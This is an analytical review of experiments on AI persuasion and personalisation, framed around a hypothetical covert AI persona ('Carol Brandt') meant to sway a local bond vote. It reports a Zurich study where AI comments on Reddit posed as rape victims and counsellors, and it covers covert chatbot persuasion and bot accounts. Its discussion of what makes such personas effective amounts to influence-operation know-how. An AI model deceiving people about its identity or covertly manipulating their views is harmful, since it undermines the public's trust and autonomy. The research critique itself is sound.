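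Post-training is further training after a model has learned from its main body of text. The version that worked here used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the second model picked one. This worked much better on open models than on commercial ones, whose drafts may have been too similar to offer much choice. OpenAI's own post-training had a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.50 points, about eight times the gain from personal data.

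The gain of 0.43 points is clearly above zero but only about a twentieth of the effect of an average conversation. The researchers supplied personal data in three ways. They added the participant's existing opinion and written reasons for it to the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included this information plus nine further details (such as age, gender, education, party, and how much the issue mattered to the person), and gave the same information to the model that picked the replies. None of the three methods added more than a point.

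The first method is a fairly favorable test of tailoring, because a person's own reasons should be more useful to a persuader than their age. One explanation for the small gain is that a chatbot without the data can still learn about people from what they type. If someone types "I can't afford another tax rise", the model doesn't need to know in advance that they are a pensioner. If so, the experiments measured the advantage of having the information earlier, and tailoring might add more to a single post, whose author can't learn from replies before writing it.

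The results on wording also weigh against psychological tailoring. Telling the model to recast the issue in the listener's moral values, a tactic people often recommend to campaigners, worked significantly worse than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Persuasion was instead associated with the number of checkable claims, at about 0.30 points for each additional claim in a conversation. The claims did not have to be true, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims less often when told to use information (62 per cent of the time) than otherwise (78 per cent). Carol's operator could therefore face a trade-off, since short, dry posts that sound like a neighbour's have little room for facts.

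### Does thinking harder change persuasion?

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used GPT-4 to test both the elaboration likelihood model and the idea that a tailored message persuades more than a generic one. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. Everybody in the treatment groups encountered arguments against their own position, in one of four forms:

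- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to what the person had said in the survey
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change

Persuasion did not increase in that order, although Argyle and colleagues expected it to, because each step should make the message more relevant or make people think more. Most of the treatments moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the first three forms differed little. The motivational interview was usually the weakest and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration.

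Argyle and colleagues had enough people to detect differences of about 1.5 points between the forms. Detecting a gain from tailoring of 0.43 points, as in the British experiments, would have taken about twelve times as many people, so the two results are compatible.

The tailored and generic messages also made similar arguments, which makes the null result on tailoring less surprising. When GPT-4o summarised each message's main argument in one sentence, the summaries of the two kinds of message largely overlapped. Argyle and colleagues consider this a strength of the design, since it means that one group did not simply receive better arguments. But it also means that tailoring changed the presentation of a case more than the case itself. An operator who switches Carol from property tax to batteries makes a bigger change than the study tested.

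Argyle and colleagues suggest that the elaboration theory may need revising, but their experiments test only part of it. The theory says that people who think hard respond to the quality of the arguments, so more thought should make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, which need not increase persuasion on average. The experiments relied on conversations of no more than a few minutes to make people think. The researchers also left out cues about the speaker's group, because earlier work suggested that such cues can stop information from persuading people. The experiments therefore don't test the prediction that matters most for personas, that a speaker's identity counts for less as the listener thinks more. Testing it would require varying both the speaker and the amount of thought.

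The British experiments did find a large advantage for conversation over a single message, 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for the later GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues could have detected differences that size, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The longer conversations may have given the models time to present more facts, which would fit the finding about checkable claims. If so, conversation persuades by delivering more information, not necessarily by making people think harder.

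### Choosing what to tailor to

Before the large 2025 experiments, the evidence for demographic tailoring was weak. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reported an experiment with 8,587 participants on four political issues. Participants entered their demographic and political details into a web application, which passed the details to GPT-4 to write a message for each of them. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. In the University of Oxford's announcement of the results (2024), Margetts said the findings went some way towards challenging technology leaders' "grand claims" about microtargeting, and that GPT's untargeted "best message" was itself persuasive.

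One explanation in the announcement is that the language models of the time could not always reproduce the range of opinions within narrow demographic groups. A model given only the information that someone is a 61-year-old white Republican woman has to guess what she cares about, and if the guess is wrong, she may see a stereotype of herself. A message for everybody avoids that risk. Caffier and colleagues similarly suggest that readers may have found their mismatched charity posts less relevant than untargeted ones.

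Earlier work without language models had been more favourable to tailoring. In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues pretested a set of messages and used machine learning to choose which ones to show to which people. On immigration, targeted messages did about 70 per cent better, but targeting by several traits worked no better than targeting by party alone. On universal basic income, messages moved opinion whether or not they were targeted. Chloe Wittenberg, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News (2023), in *Study*, that it matters "not just whether microtargeting is effective, but also when".

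Demographic traits may be poor targets because they reveal little about why people hold their opinions. Suppose two of Carol's readers, both 61, oppose the bus bond, one because of the cost and the other out of distrust of the school board. A message for people over 55 treats them alike. Tailoring a message to the motive behind an attitude, which psychologists call functional matching, would mean sending them different posts. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reviews the conflicting results on personalisation and cites an argument that tailoring should use richer psychological characteristics, such as personality or moral values, instead of demographics.

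In 2024 experiments by Sandra Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote messages to suit people's psychological profiles. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that these had significantly more influence than untailored messages, both on how persuasive people found them and on behavioural outcomes such as willingness to pay or donate. Akbulut and colleagues contrast this with the small gain in the British experiments. However, the two sets of experiments differ in more than the traits they used. Matz and colleagues tested short messages, and some of their outcomes were ratings of the message, which are a weak guide to whether it changed anybody's mind.

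*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies in which people rated political advertisements matched to their personalities as more persuasive than mismatched ones. As with the charity appeals, the gap may exist only because mismatched messages put people off.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) first showed 400 people advertisements designed for readers high in openness or neuroticism, some written by a language model and some by human experts. Readers with the matching trait preferred the AI's advertisement 51.1 per cent of the time, a statistical tie. Since both versions were tailored, the tie shows that a language model can tailor advertisements as well as a person, but not whether tailoring makes them more persuasive. In a second study, with 800 people, the advertisements used general appeals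 such as authority and scarcity, and people preferred the AI's version 59.1 per cent of the time. The AI's advantage over human writers thus appeared when it was not tailoring to anyone. But the advertisements also differed in other ways between the two studies, and preferring an advertisement is not the same as buying the product.

### Tailoring the style and the argument separately

In the partisan role-play experiment, GPT-4 changed its style and its arguments together, whereas *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) varied them independently. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical shares as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. Real market data supported several rankings, so there was no right answer. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned beforehand.

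The AI matched its manner of speaking to the personality of half the participants. For an independently chosen half, it framed its arguments around their demographic details and values. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments stayed the same. Participants noticed both kinds of personalisation, but only tailoring the arguments reliably changed their rankings. With tailored arguments, 59.2 per cent reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent otherwise, and the odds of moving further towards the AI's recommendation doubled (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38).

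This is the best evidence so far that message tailoring and style matching have different effects, but each comparison had only 120 people per group. A comparison of that size can miss an effect of up to about 0.36 SD, so the null result for style rules out only a large gain. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, but even the lower end of the interval for tailored arguments is a worthwhile gain.

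Rahman and colleagues found no sign that the tailored arguments made people like or trust the AI more. Ratings of its response quality, its intelligence, people's willingness to return to it, and several similar measures showed no detectable differences, so a platform that looked only at these ratings would have missed the persuasive effect. Participants did say that they felt more influenced. People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved the most, even though they judged its advice less correct.

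Investment advice is also a favourable setting for tailoring. A person's age and priorities affect which shares suit them but have less bearing on whether vaccine mandates work, and people are unlikely to have firm opinions about three anonymous companies. The bus bond is somewhere in between. Pensioners on fixed incomes have a particular stake in property tax, so an argument about tax may persuade them because it is a better argument for them. Reviews that Rahman and colleagues cite are consistent with this. Across 57 studies of printed health materials, tailoring to readers' characteristics and behaviour helped change what they did, but reviews of matching in general find that its effects depend heavily on which characteristic the message matches.

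### Why the results differ

The studies seem to conflict mostly because they use different comparisons. Personalised GPT-4 looks much more persuasive than a stranger with four minutes to write an opening argument, but its advantage over GPT-4 without the personal data is smaller. The most precise estimate of that second difference, from the British experiments, is under half a point on a 100-point scale. The larger effects come mostly from smaller studies, and some come from comparisons with a mismatched message or from people's ratings of the text.

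The remaining difference is probably real. Tailoring seems to add most when the personal facts are directly relevant to the decision and people have no settled view. It seems to add least in political conversations, where a capable model can already produce plenty of good general arguments. No experiment has randomly varied these conditions, so this pattern is an inference from studies that also differ in many other ways.

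Newer models might tailor better than older ones. Three of these studies used GPT-4, a 2023 model, to write messages or debate, and the newest models in the British experiments were GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. In the British experiments, the gain from personal data was about the same across methods and studies. That is some evidence against rapid improvement, but we can't infer much from it about the much stronger models of late 2026. A model that can infer motives from a person's posts would not need to rely on age and party, and could in principle do the functional matching that earlier models had to guess at.

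### From paid conversations to ordinary use

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose the topics themselves. Tests of personalised comments on Reddit and demographic advertisements on Meta used existing platforms, but Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that, for eight weeks, secretly argued against their existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others kept the ordinary chatbot and had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

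Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as far as the single conversation, which moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the reason is that participants rarely saw the arguments. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of its conversations with the treatment group, and 40 per cent of that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the arguments also had little effect on the people who did see them. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD among people who received at least one, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions had a median length of 54 words, against 212 in the open conversation. Participants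 whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw more of these arguments but were no more persuaded.

The experiment did not vary tailoring, since every covert argument opposed the participant's own view, but it does suggest that survey results are an upper limit. Nobody has tested whether the gain from personal data shrinks in the same proportion as the rest of the effect. If it did, the 0.43 points in the British experiments would become about 0.04.

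Unlike the chatbot, Carol can post about the bond whenever she likes, without waiting for a reader to mention school buses. But her readers can ignore her, and a neighbour who keeps returning to one subject attracts attention. Even with the restrained version of the chatbot, users were 0.128 SD more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them, and 0.113 SD less inclined to keep using it.

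## Field tests on live platforms

Velez and colleagues recruited voters who knew they were in a study. Other researchers have tried to influence people who did not know they were being studied: Twitter users who had insulted a stranger, Reddit users who had asked for arguments against their own opinions, and Facebook and Instagram users who saw an advertisement. People probably behave more naturally in such tests than in a paid survey, but the researcher has less control over who sees what. Of these three tests, only the Twitter experiment randomly varied who seemed to be speaking.

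### Rebukes from strangers on Twitter

Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested whether a stranger's rebuke would make white men use fewer racist slurs, and whether the stranger's race mattered. In August and September 2015 he searched Twitter for men who had just sent another user a particularly offensive slur for Black people. He left out minors, men who seemed to be joking with friends, and accounts where less than 3 per cent of recent tweets contained offensive words. He randomly assigned the remaining 242 men to five groups, balanced by how anonymous their accounts were.

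One group received no reply. Each man in the other four groups got a reply, within a day of using the slur, from an account that Munger controlled. The reply, worded the same for everyone, began "Hey man" and reminded him that such language hurts real people. The accounts, which Munger calls bots, all showed the same cartoon man in professional clothes, but his skin was light or dark and his name typically white or Black (Greg or Rasheed, for example). Munger also bought followers for some of the accounts.

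| Apparent sender | Men in group | Use of the slur, compared with men who got no reply |
|---|---|---|
| White man, 500–550 followers | 50 | 0.26 fewer a day over the first week |
| White man, 0–10 followers | 49 | Smaller fall, not significant |
| Black man, 500–550 followers | 48 | Smaller fall, not significant |
| Black man, 0–10 followers | 44 | Smaller fall, not significant |

The effect of the popular white account faded. Use of the slur fell by an average of 0.16 a day over two weeks and 0.11 a day over a month. After two months Munger found no significant difference. He estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in the month after the rebuke, or just under four fewer each.

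Because the words never changed, this experiment comes closer than the tests on Reddit and Meta to measuring a match effect in the strict sense. But Munger's main analysis compares each kind of account with no reply at all, whereas the match effect is the difference between the effects of the white and Black accounts. With about 50 men in a group, a direct comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.57 SD or more, or somewhat smaller ones after adjusting for how often the men had used the slur before. The subjects were also all white men, so the experiment can't show whether white accounts persuade white men in particular or have more authority with everybody, a problem the crossed design solves.

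Another possible explanation is that the white account's rebuke was surprising. The harasser expects a Black man to object to a slur against Black people, and a Black man has an obvious stake in the matter. A white man has less at stake, and people tend to trust a source who takes an unexpected position. If that is why the white account worked, its resemblance to the harasser mattered mainly because it made the rebuke unexpected.

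The results also depended on how much the men had revealed about themselves. The fall in slurs appeared among the 158 men who showed neither a real name nor a photograph of themselves, but not among the other 84. Munger had predicted the opposite. He explains the result with a variant of social identity theory in which anonymous people think of themselves less as individuals and more as members of a group, so they follow its norms more readily. But Munger must have had little evidence that the anonymous men were white, so the match is least certain in the group where it seemed to work. Among the 84, a rebuke from the Black account with few followers was followed by an increase of 0.28 slurs a day in the first week. With about 17 men per group, this is very weak evidence of a backlash.

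Munger's estimate barely depends on how he treated men who stopped tweeting. He assumed they had also stopped using the slur, which could have biased the result because more men went quiet in the group with the popular white account (18 per cent) than in the group with the popular Black one (4 per cent). When he assumed instead that these men had kept using it as before, the first-week fall was 0.25 rather than 0.26.

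The follower counts may be the most useful part of the study for someone operating a persona like Carol Brandt. An account with a white face and hardly any followers had no significant effect, so resemblance may need some sign of status, which Munger bought in the form of followers. His later *Experimentally Reducing Partisan Incivility on Twitter* (2017) does not help separate the effects of resemblance and status, because its accounts always shared the subject's politics and varied the moral appeal in the message.

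Munger's university review board allowed him to run the experiment without asking the men for consent or telling them about it afterwards. He argued that a stranger's rebuke was within what Twitter users normally expect, and that a debriefing would have given his personal details to people with a record of harassment. Only three of the men accused the accounts of being bots.

### The Zurich test on r/changemyview

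On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view has shifted awards the responsible comment a "delta", after the mathematical symbol for change. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly entered AI-written comments in these discussions. The researchers have remained anonymous, but their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes the procedure:

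1. A language model filtered out posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after December 2023, when the training data of the oldest model ended.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to a generic, a personalised or a community-aligned reply, balancing topic and reading difficulty.
3. For personalised replies, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
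4. Language models drafted 16 replies. Generic and personalised replies came from a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and only the personalised ones used the guessed traits. Community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten rules.
5. A model acting as judge put the drafts through a knockout tournament.
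6. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and a semi-automated account posted it after a random delay centred on 15 minutes.

The team replied to 1,061 posts. It then discarded every post that had since disappeared from the forum, which left 478.

| Kind of comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
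| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Written by ordinary users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The personalised and generic replies can be compared fairly because the same models wrote both and they were assigned to posts at random. Personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better. If each of the three groups had about 160 posts, the confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. The profile may not have helped, or it may have raised the success rate by more than half. This result is as inconclusive as Salvi and colleagues' corrected result for personalised debate in the laboratory.

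The community-aligned replies, the study's closest equivalent to a style match, did about 8 points worse than the generic ones (interval roughly 0.5 to 15). This doesn't prove that sounding like the forum's regulars puts people off, because the community-aligned replies also came from one retrained model instead of a mix of three, which gave the judge less variety to choose from.

The comparison with ordinary users produced the headlines, and the Zurich team wrote that its models had surpassed every known benchmark of human persuasiveness. Even if none of the discarded posts would have earned a delta, the AI comments would have succeeded about 70 times in 1,061, or 6.6 per cent, still more than double the human rate. But the comparison was not randomised. Ordinary users pick their own posts and usually arrive later, and some write only a sentence, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over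 15 others. The team reports that the results held after it adjusted for how quickly the comments arrived. It also found that the generic replies had a higher success rate than about 98 per cent of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and than 96 per cent of the experts, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that.

The discarded posts could also distort the comparison among the AI comments if posters deleted discussions more readily after one kind of reply than another. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, faults the study for not controlling for deleted posts, or for trolls or other bots among the posters.

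A delta is an odd measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026) notes that the poster alone awards it and that a yes-or-no signal misses smaller shifts. It can also mark a modest concession. The Zurich team reproduces an example from a discussion about paying some teachers more, in which the poster gives a delta to a reply that raised "factors that I previously ignored". Nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a month later.

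The forum is also an unusually good place to persuade people, because the poster has chosen the subject and asked for opposing arguments. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests how much that matters. When they told participants to discuss social media, a chatbot with secret instructions to speak well of it moved attitudes by 0.168 SD, about five times as much as their main chatbot did over eight weeks of waiting for a chance to persuade. The forum results may therefore overstate how much similar messages would persuade people who haven't asked for opposing arguments.

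### Why the invented identities have no price

Many of the Zurich comments included invented personal histories. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the forum's moderators list accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

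Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that became public after the experiment. They used a language model to label the comments and themselves checked a sample of the identity labels. The writer claimed an identity in the first person in 42.9 per cent of the comments, including mild claims such as being a centrist. The comment referred to the identity of the poster or of some other group in 46.1 per cent. Appeals to personal experience appeared in 64.7 per cent, and claims of formal credentials in only 3.9 per cent.

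The study can't show that these identities explain the high success rates, because the researchers randomised what the model knew about the poster but let the model decide whether to claim an identity. Comments outside the personalised group also claimed identities. If each group produced about a third of the comments, at most about 510 were personalised, but 657 comments claimed an identity, so at least nearly 150 of those claims must have come from the other two groups.

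Comparing the comments that claimed an identity with those that didn't would not settle the matter either, because the models chose when to claim one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts about personal matters yield a delta 25 per cent of the time and posts about policy 10 per cent, whatever the reply says. If the two kinds of post are equally common, and models claim an identity in 70 per cent of replies to personal posts and 30 per cent of replies to policy posts, comments with an identity will succeed 20.5 per cent of the time and the others 14.5 per cent. Claiming an identity would appear to raise the success rate by six points even though it had no effect.

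Even this flawed comparison would be hard to extend, because the public release doesn't show which group or model each comment came from. Measuring the effect would have required one more random assignment per post, to decide whether the reply could claim an identity. A second could have decided whether that identity matched the poster's, which is the question for Carol. Her persona also has a name, a photograph and a history that her neighbours see for months, whereas the Zurich identities were claims inside single comments.

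### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had collected the data, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. According to the moderators, the university's ethics commission had authorised values-based arguments, but the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

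The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. The study was one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, and the only one with AI bots, according to Swissinfo. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling anyone on the forum.

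The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that posters on this forum ask for opposing arguments anyway, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking a rule. The university's ethics commission agreed that the work had yielded important insights at minimal risk, but the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, as Retraction Watch reports in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the damage to the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people.

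The researchers' defence is much stronger for hiding the AI than for inventing identities. Labelling the comments "written by AI" would have changed what they were testing. But they could have banned the AI from claiming to be a rape survivor without changing the test, since none of the three kinds of reply called for it, and they could have enforced the ban because a researcher read every comment before it was posted. The moderators' claim that the study showed nothing new seems to me too strong, but the study did not need deception on this scale to get its results.

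Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned all the accounts and announced formal legal demands. It also refined its detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The moderators listed 13 accounts that were still active, and Jaidka and Ahmed count 33 in the public comments, so Reddit had probably removed about 20 for breaking its terms before most users heard of the experiment. The Zurich team had reported that no user of the forum suggested that AI was writing the comments, but a platform can see patterns of account behaviour that readers can't.

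The researchers decided not to publish and withdrew public access to their draft, though Retraction Watch keeps a copy. The best-known field test of AI persuasion therefore exists only as an extended abstract.

### Human and bot accounts on Reddit

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) randomised only whether a Reddit account appeared to be a human or a bot. One account looked like an ordinary user and gave no hint of age or gender. The other introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each gave small awards to fairly inexperienced users for a post or comment, with a message that either praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity or said the user had won a lottery. Including a group that received nothing, the experiment had nine groups and 2,442 observations.

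Recipients were more likely to write back to the human account. But over the next 12 hours, recipients of awards from either account posted no more than users who had received no award, and lottery awards from the bot were followed by fewer and shorter contributions. That last result might be due to chance, because Oda and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number. An award is also a much weaker stimulus than an argument. Still, passing for human seems to help an operator who wants to start conversations.

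### Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested tailored wording in advertisements on Meta's platforms. No persona was involved. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B each write 13 advertisements for each of 20 articles in *The Guardian*, 780 in all. One of the 13 was for a general audience. The other 12 covered four audiences (women, men, people aged 18 to 24, and people aged 55 or over) and three kinds of tailoring:

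- Linguistic tailoring changes the tone or addresses the group by name. The version for older people began "Fellow adventurers (55+)".
- Conceptual tailoring adds themes that the model associates with the group and the article doesn't contain, such as empowerment for women.
- Contextual tailoring picks out parts of the article that might appeal to the group, such as the physical challenge of a hike for men.

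GPT-4o then scored the advertisements, and El Fraihi and colleagues took the best ones from a single article about trekking across Corsica. The live results therefore come from 13 short texts about one hike. The researchers ran a separate UK test of five versions for each audience: a picture with no text, the general text and the three tailored texts. The table shows the percentage of people reached who liked, shared, saved or otherwise interacted with each version.

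| Audience | Picture only | General text | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55+ | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

No kind of tailoring significantly raised engagement overall. El Fraihi and colleagues report one significant drop compared with the picture alone, for linguistic tailoring among older people. Their regression appears to pool all four tests; if so, some of those older people saw text addressed to men or to women. In the test for the older audience, the linguistic version did about as well as the picture alone but 5 or 6 points worse than each of the other three texts.

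The linguistic version had more mixed results against the general text. It did 6 points better among women and young people, but worse among men and older people. Each of the three larger gaps is about 2.4 standard errors, which would look significant in isolation, but the table allows 12 such comparisons and none remains significant after correcting for that. Tailoring may well help some groups and annoy others, but one hike is too little evidence to tell.

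Meta's A/B testing tool, which El Fraihi and colleagues used, adds a further problem. It splits an audience into groups that don't overlap and gives each group a different advertisement. This would be a proper randomised experiment if everyone in each group saw its advertisement, but each version reached only about 500 to 800 people. Meta's delivery system chose them, favouring those it predicted would engage with that version. The people who saw the linguistic version may therefore have already differed from those who saw the general one.

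Suppose the committee opposing the school bus bond tests an advertisement about property tax against one about batteries in the cold. The platform shows the first mostly to retired homeowners, who interact with 25 per cent of what they see, and the second mostly to young parents, who interact with 10 per cent. The tax advertisement gets a much higher interaction rate, even if every individual would have responded identically to both. The platform can also make a poor advertisement look effective by showing it to the few people who like it. El Fraihi and colleagues accept this and treat their figures as the results an advertiser would get, not as the effect of the wording on a given person.

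El Fraihi and colleagues also showed the four text versions to 800 people in a survey, 200 from each audience, and asked which appealed to them most. Among women, 42 per cent chose the general text and 13 per cent the linguistic one, but on Meta women had engaged more with the linguistic version, 27 per cent against 21. Young people's answers differed from their behaviour in the same way. Older people preferred the conceptual version for themselves, but when asked what would appeal to people like them, they most often chose the linguistic version, which had done worst of the four with their age group. Some of the mismatch could come from the platform, since delivery on Meta was not random. Even so, asking a panel which version they like would be a poor way for an operator to choose a persona's wording.

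### Wording that changes who sees the message

El Fraihi and colleagues then removed all targeting and let Meta decide which users in the UK would see each advertisement. They ran 30 identical copies of each version for 12 hours and compared the audience with that of the picture alone. Any difference came from how the platform responded to the text, so this experiment isolates the effect of wording on reach, the separate channel through which Carol won most of her votes in the invented example.

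| Text written for | Share measured | Picture only | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 62.7% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| Men | Men | 62.7% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 18–24 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Aged 55+ | Aged 55+ | 14.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |

El Fraihi and colleagues report shifts of "up to 8%" towards the intended audience, meaning about 8 percentage points. Addressing women directly raised their share of the audience from 37 to 46 per cent, an increase of more than a fifth, at no extra cost and without targeting settings. Anyone who can prompt a language model could do the same, even on a platform that restricts targeting by gender.

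Tailoring backfired for older people, whose share fell from 14 to about 8 per cent with two of the three tailored texts. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's system did not associate the hiking article with older users, and that the added cues only made the advertisement look less relevant to everybody else. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a subject that the system associates with older people might give a different result.

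A persona's face might have a similar effect. Earlier audits cited by El Fraihi and colleagues found that the race and gender of the people pictured in an ad shift its delivery along the same lines. Carol's ordinary posts in a Facebook group are not advertisements, and the system that ranks them may respond differently. But if her operator paid to promote a post that opened with "Fellow over-55s", fewer pensioners might see it than if the post didn't mention her age.

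## Simulated audiences and AI developers' persuasion tests

Simulated audiences avoid the deception problem of the Reddit experiment because no real people take part. One language model plays a speaker with a given identity, another plays a listener with given demographics, and the researcher scores the listener's stance before and after the message. To test Carol Brandt, the invented bus driver, a researcher would have a model answer as a 61-year-old Ohio homeowner, ask it about the school bus bond, show it her post and ask again. A second run would show the same post under Tyler's name. The researcher can keep the message constant and run thousands of trials cheaply, but the method is useful only if the simulated homeowner responds as a real one would.

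### A simulated test of similarity

In the master's thesis *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) used simulated listeners to test whether similarity aids persuasion. Roy created 18 personas with 11 attributes each, including age, profession, religion and country of origin, and sorted them into three tiers of six. Personas in the first tier had almost nothing in common (one was a fisherman in Ghana, another a Russian AI researcher in Germany). Those in the second shared about half their attributes, and those in the third shared about 90 per cent. Several in the third were Japanese software engineers aged around 30.

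Nine language models took turns as speaker and listener. The speaker wrote a paragraph in character, for or against a statement about the war in Ukraine. The listener answered five questions about the statement before and after reading the paragraph, and Roy converted the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer into five numbers between 0 and 1. Let P be these numbers before the argument and Q the numbers afterwards, each set scaled to add up to 1, and let M be the average of the two. Roy's persuasion score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

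JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The score is zero if the listener's answers stay the same, and rises as they move apart. The average score was about 1.6 per cent higher in the 90 per cent similarity tier than in the 0 per cent tier. Scores averaged roughly 0.13, so the gain was about 0.002. Most models gained more between the first two tiers than between the last two, and some did worse at 90 per cent similarity than at 50 per cent.

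The choice of listener model mattered far more. Average scores ranged from about 0.04 with a DeepSeek model as the listener to about 0.25 with Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

The score also ignores direction. Roy gives the example of a listener who swings from firm disbelief to firm belief, which comes to about 0.17 by the formula. A listener who swings the opposite way gets the same score, so an argument that drives people away counts as persuasive. The example also raises doubts about the scale. If Roy applied the formula as written, an average of 0.13 means that simulated listeners came fairly close to reversing their views after one paragraph, which real people rarely do.

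Even among models, the study doesn't isolate the effect of matching speaker to audience. Roy paired personas only with others in their own tier, so the fisherman never argued with the Japanese engineers. The engineers may have been easier to persuade, whoever was speaking. A crossed design, which also pairs personas across tiers, is meant to rule this out. Each speaker also wrote its own paragraph, so the argument changed along with the identity.

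### Do simulated listeners hold the right opinions?

A simulated audience needs to hold roughly a group's opinions to react as its members would. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 simulated Korean citizens, played by OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, eight policy questions from two national surveys. Within demographic groups, the simulated answers differed from the human ones by 29 percentage points on average. On one question about work and family, every simulated citizen chose a side that only 61 per cent of real respondents had chosen.

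The simulation was no better at reproducing differences between groups. When the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulation got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversed it in 51 and showed a tie in 10. It did worse on the 39 comparisons where the human difference was larger than five points, getting 14 right and reversing 19. A simulated test of Carol among "over-55s" could therefore easily start with listeners who lean the wrong way for their age.

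Giving the model more biographical detail helped only up to a point. The average gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with four demographic attributes and 31 with a full life story. The simulated people were also too alike. Two with the same sex, age group, education and region gave an identical pair of answers on the original questionnaire 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real respondents.

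Jang and colleagues had groups of six simulated citizens debate for three rounds, and between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides. These changes do not by themselves show persuasion, because in five of the six models tested, the groups ended up in nearly the same place when each citizen could see only its own earlier remarks. Reminding a simulated citizen of its starting position sharply reduced the changes. Before-and-after scores like Roy's therefore need a comparison group that hears from nobody. Without one, any drift cancels out in comparisons between tiers only if it is equally strong in all of them.

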